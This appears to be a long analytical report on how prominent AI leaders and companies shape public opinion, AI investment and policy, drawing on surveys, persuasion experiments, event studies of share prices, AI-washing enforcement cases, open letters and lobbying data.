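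The effects of other messages have lasted longer. In a July 2021 study, Americans watched either a television clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies or one about making a chicken sandwich. From a list of nine companies, those who saw the political clip wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more than those who saw the sandwich clip. A week later, without either group seeing another clip, the difference was 0.23.

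Real audiences may hear Altman or Elon Musk every week for years. If each message has a small lasting effect, many could add up to a large change that no single-message experiment would detect. Repetition could also add very little, because people have already heard the argument or because they hear the opposite one just as often. According to the 2021 study, even a pared-down experiment with only three groups would need more than 12,000 people to distinguish the effect of two messages from that of one, assuming the second worked as well as the first.

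Past exposure affects single-message experiments too. By 2024, most of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had probably heard that AI might destroy humanity, so the experiments measured what five more headlines did to people who already knew the idea. The experiments can't show what participants would have believed if they had never heard it. Testing that would require people who had missed the debate, and they would differ from everyone else in many other ways.

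Experiments can also exaggerate the influence of a message. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before continuing, whereas a newspaper reader can stop after the headline. Surveys rarely include the replies to public claims. For example, when Amodei denied wanting to hand human control to AI, his critics answered within days, and many people would have read the claim and the criticism in the same article.

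## How closely do prominent views match those of the public?

Experiments can measure how one message changes opinion, but not how far apart the public and AI's leaders are after years of such messages. To measure that gap, researchers need to ask both groups about the same things, but famous people rarely answer surveys. Researchers have instead used interviews that prominent people gave to journalists, or surveyed larger groups that share something with them, such as the staff of an AI company.

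### One hundred prominent people and 330 Americans

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It uses Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, a much broader group than the ten leaders in CARMA's count. The list included 43 chief executives and founders, but also academics, artists and policymakers, and more than two-thirds of the 100 worked outside Silicon Valley.

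The researchers read Time's interviews with these people, picked out 71 distinct hopes and 56 fears, and reworded them in a common style. They recruited 330 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. These participants wrote down their own hopes and fears and read those of at least five people on the list. They then saw ten random pairs of statements drawn from 20 of the prominent people's hopes and 20 of their fears. For each pair, they imagined life ten years ahead and chose the goal they would wish society had spent money on. The researchers used these choices to rank all 40 statements.

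To compare a group of prominent people with the public, the researchers checked where the things that group mentioned fell in the public's order:

Misalignment = sum of (mentions × public rank) / total mentions

The rank runs from 0 at the top of the public's list to 1 at the bottom. A group that mentioned human oversight three times (rank 0.05) and the danger of too much regulation once (rank 1) would score (3 × 0.05 + 1) / 4, or about 0.29. A group whose concerns had no relation to the public's would score about 0.5.

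Among the prominent people on the list, those under 38 had views closest to the public's, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older people's views were furthest from the public's, and those of billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley were also a poor match. Billionaires talked about AI making people more productive and creative and giving them more leisure, while the public worried about jobs and inequality. Older people stressed global instability and democratic oversight of AI, both of which the public ranked low.

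The views of women and people of colour on the list matched those of their counterparts in the sample poorly, but this result is shaky. The 330 people in the sample judged ten pairs each, so each statement appeared in only about 165 comparisons. People of colour made only about 60 of those, which is too few to put 40 statements in a reliable order.

Job losses were the most common theme in both groups. After that, the public wrote mostly about better medicine and other services, misuse of AI, help with repetitive tasks, and misinformation. The prominent people talked about privacy, misuse of AI and the need to regulate it, innovation, and conflict between countries. They also described benefits in more detail, which is unsurprising because Time had interviewed them about their own work.

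Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while prominent people emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. This is their interpretation, because interviews can't reveal a motive and many people on the list had no AI product to sell. Their data also suggest that the two groups partly agree. Of the 40 statements, the public ranked human oversight third, "strict guardrails" fourth, and preventing strict regulation from slowing AI down last.

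The ranking also left out any worry that nobody on the list of prominent people had raised, because participants could only rank things those people had said. Wording probably affected the results too. Avoiding AI that can cause violence came fifth, but avoiding its use to develop "novel pathogens" came 34th, although a new disease could kill far more people than most kinds of violence.

### What the public thought in 2026

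Surveys of the general public show more pessimism than most AI executives express. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults conducted in February and March. It found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative effect, and 32% expected the effect to be equally positive and negative. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

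People were more hopeful about some uses of AI than about AI in general. Over half (57%) expected it to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy and 5% expected it to help relations with China. Almost half opposed new data centres in their area, and 21% supported them.

About two-thirds (65%) said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI's effect to be very positive. People can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still want more regulation, though Marc Andreessen's manifesto might suggest otherwise.

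Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations from individual leaders without naming the speakers. Far fewer voters agreed with the statements by Sam Altman, David Sacks and Andreessen than with the Pope's, but voters did not widely reject the industry's views. More than a third took no side on each of the three statements. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's, about half as many as agreed, and 21% disagreed with Sacks's. Andreessen's split voters almost evenly, with 31% against it.

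### How wording and sponsors affect the polls

Toscano and Stone also found that 71% of voters had a negative view of AI's effect on society, far more than the 42% in the Annenberg survey. The difference may come entirely from the answer options. Voters had to call AI "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting", with no neutral option. Among Annenberg respondents who took a side, 71% were also negative. The exact match is partly luck, because the questions were different, but it shows how much a middle option can change the result.

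People can also sound more hopeful when asked a narrower question. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Overall sentiment was 42 out of 100, on the negative side, but people tended to expect AI to speed up economic growth, though not to create jobs. That seems to contradict the Annenberg survey, in which 19% expected AI to help the economy. Opinion may have changed in the seven months between the surveys, but people who expect growth without jobs could also reasonably say that AI will be bad for "the economy".

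Sponsors choose the survey questions, and this may matter more than any pressure on the answers. The Institute for Family Studies, which published Toscano and Stone and supports state regulation, asked voters when companies should pay penalties for harm. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes as well as their fears, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Someone who saw only the first survey would get a different impression of what AI brings to mind for people than someone who saw only the second.

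However, sponsors with opposing interests sometimes get similar results. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people feared job losses from AI, an awkward finding for a company that sells it. Medicine was the main source of hope in both that survey and Annenberg's. Findings like these are easier to trust than a percentage from a single question. Some of Toscano and Stone's respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI companies.

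### When safety and innovation compete

Most people will say yes to more regulation if it appears to have no drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made the choice harder with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented policies. The policies' features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each judged nine pairs. Each policy aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

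People choosing between pairs of policies were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a policy if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That understates the preference somewhat, because both policies in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When one was for safety and the other for innovation, the published figures imply that people picked safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

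The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much, and countries disagreed about them:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the UK | Safety | Governments | International |
| US | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| India and South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
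| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

Chinese participants leaned towards safety too, but the difference could have been due to chance. Across the seven countries, people wanted governments to make the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace.

The wording may have slightly favored safety, because the option to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" mentions people and the option to strengthen "technological innovation in AI" does not. To reduce this problem, Lundgren and Tallberg described both the benefits and the dangers of AI before people chose. But no policy came with a drawback, such as slower growth or a later cancer treatment, so the experiment can't show how much innovation people would give up for more safety.

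About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check. Careless answers usually make real preferences harder to detect rather than creating false ones, and the results were slightly stronger among participants who passed.

The researchers also looked separately at highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. This group also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else did, and it preferred governments to firms more strongly than everyone else did. Few of these people are famous or work in AI, but the finding suggests that successful people may worry less about safety than the public does, whether or not they own AI shares.

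### Are insiders better informed or just different?

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August. The growth figures and the averages for working hours below come from a summary of the research on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differing expectations of AI progress to 2030").

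| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (for US adults, only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 (for US adults, only workers) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (for US adults, only workers) | 28% | 75% |
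| Economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's survey answers into Anthropic's economic model, so nobody in the survey predicted growth of 17.1% themselves. Even the public's answers imply growth at about twice the recent US rate, so ordinary Americans are not dismissing AI.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The groups seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it will save, rather than about how that would affect the labour market.

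Some of the gap exists because people answered for their own jobs. A nurse who expects AI to do a tenth of her work may be as correct as a programmer who expects it to do nine-tenths of his. On the question about a Nobel-level discovery, everyone was predicting the same event, so different answers do reflect disagreement.

Anthropic's staff may be better informed about that event, since they see models before the public does. Their workplace is also unusual. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff may be seeing early what other workplaces will become, or overestimating how easily a hospital or a building firm could work the same way. Many of them also own shares in the company, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job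 there.

In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in where it is heading. Many insiders expect both larger benefits and greater dangers from AI than the public does, so a single scale from hope to fear would miss much of the difference between their views.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who did well on a short quiz about AI supported regulation more, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance explained the public's caution. In the study by Moreira and colleagues, people who understood AI better were also more hopeful about it. Neither finding shows that knowledge caused these views, but together they suggest that people can easily be hopeful about AI and still support regulating it.

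In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%, according to *A 50-Point Gap* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Yet both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives and worried that government oversight would be too lax. Insiders' knowledge is relevant to what AI will be able to do, but it gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept.

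Pew also found that male experts were more optimistic than female experts. Few of the most-cited AI academics are women, so reporters who call the best-known experts will probably hear more optimism than they would from an equally expert group with more women.

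## Can a few people's statements move AI investment?

Company boards, fund managers and lenders decide on AI investment, and most members of the public have no direct say. These decision-makers have often heard the same few people as everyone else, and they can have good reasons to act on a statement even if they doubt it.

### From a statement to money

Some statements contain new information. If a chief executive reveals that sales are behind plan, the shares should fall because the company is worth less than investors thought. The speaker's fame matters little in this case, since a leaked spreadsheet showing the same shortfall would have much the same effect.

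*Imitation* can spread investment without any new facts. Suppose several investors decide in turn whether to buy into an AI start-up, and each has a private hunch about it. If the first two buy, the third may reasonably think that two favourable hunches outweigh one unfavourable one, and buy as well. The fourth then reasons the same way, so a long line of purchases can rest on two people's opinions. A famous investor who goes first is more likely to start such a line. Economists published formal models of this process in 1992.

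*Fear of missing out* can lead people to invest in AI even if they don't believe the story. Clients compare a fund manager's results with a market index, and AI companies make up a large part of the main American indices. A manager who avoids AI stocks during the boom may lag the index and lose clients long before any crash proves the decision right.

Finally, a company that announces a *spending plan* is both predicting demand for AI and telling suppliers how much it will buy, as Sundar Pichai does when he raises Alphabet's planned capital expenditure. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) gives examples of the effect on suppliers' orders. The head of Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, said that 2027 was "basically booked out". Micron, a maker of memory chips, had buyers committed to more than 75% of its shipments for the 2027 financial year.

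Orders like these are much firmer than opinions, but suppliers can still misread them. If three chip makers each expect to win the same order for 100,000 chips, together they may prepare to make 300,000.

### How economic stories spread

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks that economists pay too little attention to the stories people tell one another about the economy. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, borrowed a model of disease from 1927 to explain how such stories spread. It divides a population into people who have not caught the story (S), people who are passing it on (I), and people who have lost interest (R):

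Change in S = −cSI

Change in I = cSI − rI

Change in R = rI

The contagion rate, c, is how easily a teller convinces a listener, and r is how quickly tellers lose interest. Shiller's example has 100 people and one initial teller, with c at 0.005 and r at 0.05. At the start, each teller wins over about ten others before losing interest, and almost everyone eventually picks up the story. The number of tellers rises, peaks and falls, even though neither the story nor the facts behind it change.

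By the same equations, fame should help most with stories that would not spread well on their own, because it gives them a large initial audience. If c were 0.00025, each teller would convince about half a person on average. A story that began with one teller would reach about two people in total, while one that began with 20 would reach about 32. The catchier story in Shiller's example reaches nearly everybody whether it begins with one teller or 20. The model assumes that audiences mix evenly, which real ones don't, and Shiller treats it partly as a metaphor.

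His main example is the Laffer curve, the idea that tax cuts can raise revenue if taxes are already high enough. Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974 for two senior White House officials. The curve got little attention until 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the napkin story. The idea was centuries old, and Wanniski offered no data showing that American taxes were too high. AI has comparable stories, such as those about a chatbot surprising its makers or a rival country being about to pull ahead.

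Irrelevant events can affect investors too. In surveys that Shiller ran with two colleagues, people rated a stock market crash as more likely if an earthquake had recently struck within 30 miles of them. But he warns that no controlled experiment has shown that stories cause booms or recessions. A rising market also produces optimistic stories, so stories and prices can rise together even if the stories don't affect prices.

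### How to measure the effect of a remark

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They first estimate the share's *beta*, which is how strongly it usually moves with the whole market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market rises or falls by 1%. The *abnormal return* is the part of the price change that the market does not explain:

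Abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Suppose a famous executive calls AI shares overpriced. That day the market falls 1.4%, and a chip maker with a beta of 1.5 falls 5%. The calculation is:

−5% − (1.5 × −1.4%) = −2.9%

The market's fall accounts for 2.1 of the five points. How strongly the other 2.9, the abnormal return, suggest an effect depends on how much the share moves on days without news. If ordinary daily noise has a standard deviation of 2.5%, chance alone would produce an abnormal return at least this large, in either direction, on about one day in four, so the evidence of an effect is weak. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, which here means an abnormal return of about 4.9% or more.

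Averaging many events partly cancels out the noise. Over 25 separate remarks, the noise in the average would be about 0.5%, so an average fall of 2.9% would be very strong evidence. But researchers must choose the remarks before looking at the prices. Journalists often look for a remark to explain a fall that has already happened, and they rarely write about remarks that weren't followed by a change in share prices.

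A shorter window also helps, since fewer other things happen in ten minutes than in a day. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues used this approach on Donald Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and found that the tweets lowered traders' expectations of interest rates. A prominent person's words can move a market. But presidents nominate the Federal Reserve's leaders, so traders may also have learned something about future policy from his tweets. Most AI executives have no such power over other companies.

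AI shares raise a further problem because the largest AI companies make up a big part of the market index. When Nvidia falls sharply, it pulls the index down, so subtracting the market's return removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

### Two episodes from 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model whose final training run, the company said, cost less than $6 million. On Sunday 26 January, Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia fell 17%, losing almost $600 billion in value, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%.

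Assuming a beta of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −15%, far outside its normal variation. Something about DeepSeek clearly frightened investors, but it is much less clear that Andreessen's comments did. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and news coverage was already growing. It is odd that investors reacted so late, since the cost figure had been public for a month and the model for a week. They may have needed the time to check the claims. Or, as Shiller's account would suggest, the facts mattered only once people were repeating them as a story.

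AI spending did not fall with Nvidia's share price. Eight days after the crash, Alphabet said it planned about $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, up from roughly $52 billion in 2024. An event study of share prices can therefore show a huge effect even if no company cancels a data centre.

Altman told reporters at a dinner on 14 August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and articles about the dinner appeared the next day. The S&P 500 hardly moved on Monday 18 August. On Tuesday it fell 0.6%, Nvidia fell 3.5%, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, fell more than 9%.

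Many reporters blamed the fall on Altman and on a report from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. Nvidia's abnormal return, again with a beta of 1.5, was only −2.6%, within ordinary noise. Palantir's was much larger, but a well-known short seller had just attacked its valuation. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by the head of the Federal Reserve. Altman's remark may have contributed, but only if investors took a full trading day to react to it.

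### Altman's remarks of 16 November 2026

Fifteen months later, Altman spoke at an event in Silicon Valley run by the news company Semafor. He said that many firms now make chips "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips", but that demand from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other buyers is limited. AI shares fell that day, and Duprey's headline the next day called the remarks a warning to investors.

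Shares had begun falling before most people could have heard Altman. The S&P 500 was down 0.7% before 10 a.m. in New York, according to the Associated Press' *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). A later version of the article, WGAU's *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the US market* (2026), has prices for 12:02 p.m., and the first reports of the interview seem to have come after that. Technopolis News' *Sam Altman says AI industry will be 'fine' without Jensen Huang* (2026) appeared at 1:11 p.m., so he spoke before then. Closing prices come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The last column assumes a beta of 1.5 for all three chip makers, for illustration.

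| | Change by 12:02 p.m. | Change by close | Change from 12:02 p.m. to close | Abnormal return from 12:02 p.m. to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.2% | −1.9% | −0.7% | |
| Nvidia | −2.3% | −4.1% | −1.9% | −0.8% |
| AMD | −4.6% | −5.6% | −1.0% | +0.1% |
| Broadcom | −3.1% | −3.9% | −0.8% | +0.2% |

AMD and Broadcom compete with Nvidia for orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Altman's warning applied directly to them. Yet after midday they did no worse than expected from the market's fall. Nvidia did slightly worse, but the difference was well within noise. If Altman spoke in the morning and people in the room traded at once, the earlier column would include some of the effect. That still would not explain the fall before 10 a.m., unless he spoke very early.

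Investors had several other reasons to sell. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after a personal scandal that raised national-security concerns, and on the day of Altman's remarks CNBC reported that Nvidia's board was not considering Huang's return. Nvidia was due to publish its results the next day. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections had raised the prospect of limits on data centres.

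Altman's point was not new either. Five days earlier, 임 and 김 (2026) had reported in *샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"* ("Sam Altman: 'AI demand double-counted, with short-term ups and downs'") that he told about 50 heads of Samsung companies the same thing on 31 October. At that meeting he also urged more investment in the chip supply chain. He gave a mixed message at Semafor's event too. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Heroes have flaws’* that Altman called the data-centre expansion solid and thought the industry would be fine.

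On 17 November, when Altman's remarks were public, Nvidia fell 0.4%, AMD fell 0.2% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, ended almost unchanged, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 1%, so all three did better than the market. These figures provide very little evidence that Altman moved AI shares.

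### When leaks do more than speeches

Reports about company accounts are a more likely cause of the bigger falls that followed. On 20 November, Nvidia fell 14% and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, so Nvidia's abnormal return, calculated with a beta of 1.5, was about −8.5%. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, notes that Nvidia fell despite strong results and a higher revenue forecast. Reuters had reported that day that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating Nvidia's accounting.

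That is strong evidence that Nvidia had a problem of its own that day, but it doesn't identify the problem. Huang's departure was still causing uncertainty, and Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their first full day of trading. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) stresses broader causes that had built up for weeks, including September's rise in interest rates and the elections.

Late on Thursday, 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its sales target. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and the company had expected nearly 20% more. On Friday, Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the SEC.

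Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, gives the price changes for that Friday:

| Company | Change on 4 December | Connection to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | almost −8% | Late with its accounts, and sells chips for OpenAI's data centres |
| AMD | −8% | Rival of Nvidia |
| Broadcom | almost −8% | Rival of Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | −12% | Rents computing power to OpenAI |
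| Anthropic | +4% | Rival of OpenAI |

Comparing companies helps to separate the effects of the two reports. A problem with Nvidia's paperwork should hurt Nvidia more than its rivals, and might even help them. Other chip makers rose in the first days of Nvidia's troubles in November because investors hoped they would win business from it. On 4 December they fell as much as Nvidia, and CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI, fell further. That pattern fits worry about OpenAI's demand better than worry about a late filing. It also fits a general loss of confidence in AI, although Anthropic's rise counts against that.

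Both reports relied on unnamed sources rather than famous speakers, and contained specific facts that investors could not have found in an interview. Altman had also talked about limited demand in November, but he gave no figure for how far OpenAI's sales had fallen short.

### Optimistic language and later results

Daily share prices are a poor guide to whether years of optimistic talk lead companies to build more. Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, studied that slower process by using software to find stories in American companies' texts, including annual reports filed with the SEC and conference calls in which executives discuss results with investors. Excitement about AI was one of the stories they tracked, according to the IMF's *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), an article on the same research.

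Companies expanded after they began to use more optimistic language. Over a year, hiring sped up by 2.6 percentage points more at optimistic companies than at others, and capital investment tended to rise too. The optimistic stories did not predict how well the companies' businesses would later do, which suggests that some managers were acting on mood rather than on knowledge that business was about to improve. Optimism also spread from company to company, which is consistent with Shiller's model.

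Flynn and Sastry then put these results into a model of the whole economy, in which stories account for 19% of the ups and downs in output and 32% of the fall in output during the recession of the early 2000s. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the research covers what thousands of companies wrote and said, not the influence of a few famous people. It is still the best of this evidence that talk affects real investment as well as share prices.

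Investors also tend to overreact to fashionable technologies. In a 2001 study, Michael Cooper and colleagues found that companies that added ".com" or similar terms to their names earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not they did much business online. Later researchers found that when companies with little involvement in blockchain first announced plans for it, their shares jumped and then lost most of the gain within about a month. Share prices could react the same way to AI claims on earnings calls, though AI already brings in far more revenue than blockchain did then.

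Companies' actions seem to be a better guide than their statements. Tania Babina and colleagues measured AI investment by counting employees with AI skills instead of mentions of AI. Companies that hired more of these employees went on to grow faster in sales, employment and market value. A chief executive's fame may be a bad sign for shareholders. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that after chief executives won prominent awards from the business press, their companies did worse than those of similar executives who had not won. The winners also spent more time on outside boards and writing books.

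### False claims about AI

Regulators use the term *AI washing* for false statements about AI. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used clients' data in its AI investment models when it did not. The two firms paid a total of $400,000. In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company whose AI took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had implied that the system worked without people, but staff had to step in on most orders.

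Three months later, a case against the founder of the shopping app Nate involved much more money. Prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

All of these cases concern what a product did at the time, which investigators can check. A forecast that AI will cure most diseases or replace most office workers is much harder to prosecute, even if the speaker has no good grounds for it, because nobody can show that it was false when it was made. The law therefore has the least effect on forecasts, which are the claims AI's leaders make most often.

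American law forbids false statements of important facts in connection with the sale of shares, even in casual remarks such as social media posts, but accusers must usually show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2018, Elon Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC. A jury later found him not liable to shareholders over the same post.

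Filings carry more legal risk. A company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can recover losses caused by an important false statement in its prospectus, even if the company made an honest mistake. A 1995 law protects forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

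Investors heard Nvidia's optimistic forecast well before they could read its full list of risks. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief and interim head, presented the quarter's results to them on 17 November. Nvidia missed its filing deadline, and its advisers were still working on the filing more than two weeks after the presentation. Kress explained that the company had "needed to work through a little bit more of our risks".

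OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts because its shares are not yet listed. Outsiders learned of its slower sales from a newspaper, and Altman can express confidence about demand without providing a certified revenue figure. The company plans to go public in 2027. After that, investors will be able to compare his public remarks with the filings he signs after legal review.

### Do voices or customers drive the boom?

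People who think demand drives the boom can point to very large sales. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in its fiscal second quarter, and AMD's chief executive said in 2026 that demand exceeded supply. Statements alone can't sustain sales that large. When OpenAI's sales disappointed, its suppliers' shares fell more sharply than they had after any of Altman's remarks.

A chip maker's revenue is an imperfect measure of demand, however, because its customers buy for the future they expect. Duprey notes that Nvidia expects AI laboratories that rely on its financial backing to provide "roughly a quarter of our business next year". Constantin reports that an interviewer put Nvidia's guarantee for a single OpenAI data centre in Ohio at about $105 billion. Nvidia's sales to the laboratories it backs depend partly on its own confidence in AI.

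The reaction to Huang's resignation helps to show that a prominent person's influence can come from their financial decisions as well as their speeches. Technopolis News reported that many people in the industry feared that without Huang, who had approved the guarantees, Nvidia would take fewer of the financial risks that had helped fuel the boom.

Well-known commentators have limited power to move AI investment, partly because they contradict each other. After AI shares fell on 5 November, the television host Jim Cramer called Nvidia a bargain, while the economist Skanda Amarnath warned that AI spending tends to be either "on or off" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*). Timna Tanners, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, thought that spending already under way would be hard to change before 2028, whatever happened to share prices.

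The evidence fits a limited version of the claim that prominent people and companies drive the AI boom. Their remarks rarely have a measurable effect on share prices, but their spending decisions create orders, and years of shared optimism probably lead companies to build more than they otherwise would. Researchers will eventually be able to judge from customers' payments how much of that building was justified. Until then, they could check whether each company raises its spending after its own customers use more AI or after its rivals announce bigger plans.

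## How much do prominent people and companies shape AI policy?

A chief executive can decide to build a data centre without asking anyone outside the company, but only governments can make laws. People who want to influence AI laws can sign open letters, pay lobbyists, spend money on elections, or accept invitations to hearings, summits and advisory bodies.

### Open letters

Five letters about AI received wide attention between 2023 and 2026:

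| Letter | Prominent signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
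| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 24 July 2026 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, and later Google and OpenAI | Avoid early restrictions on models that anyone can download |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development |

The pause letter contained the most precise request, and the laboratories ignored it. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

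Governments acted soon after the extinction statement, but Britain and America were already working on the subject, so the statement may only have made their plans easier to defend in public. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the statement, but he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before it. The White House had invited company heads to a meeting in early May, before the statement, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the American government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

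No government has adopted the ban on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio called for in 2025. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban in November 2026, after Alexandr Wang's essay.

The two letters of July 2026 came from inside the industry. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* began with 25 signatories, all companies or other organisations. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed later, although both mostly sell closed models, which customers can use but not download (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

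Anthropic did not sign. In a reply three days later, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, Willison reports. But he wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The open-weights signatories preferred to address such copying with narrow legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

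*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all employees of leading AI companies. About a quarter of them withheld their names, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the American government to help develop the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) explains. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), several companies may want a slower pace, but any that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. If that is right, asking a government to coordinate them is sensible, but it requires nothing of the signatories' employers until the government agrees.

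### Lobbying

Lobbyists can have more sustained contact with officials than a letter allows. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched American lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. They work for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. The number of people lobbying on these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022, or 11% of all federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26%.

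Many lobbyists work for several clients. When Tanglis and O'Grady counted each lobbyist once per client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total in 2025. Unions, universities, campaign groups and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

These figures are better evidence of how many industries AI affects than of how much power AI developers have. A lobbyist who worked mostly on taxes and mentioned AI once that year counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 AI lobbyists, and such organizations may not want the same policies as developers. A hospital that buys AI, for example, may want the developer to bear more liability.

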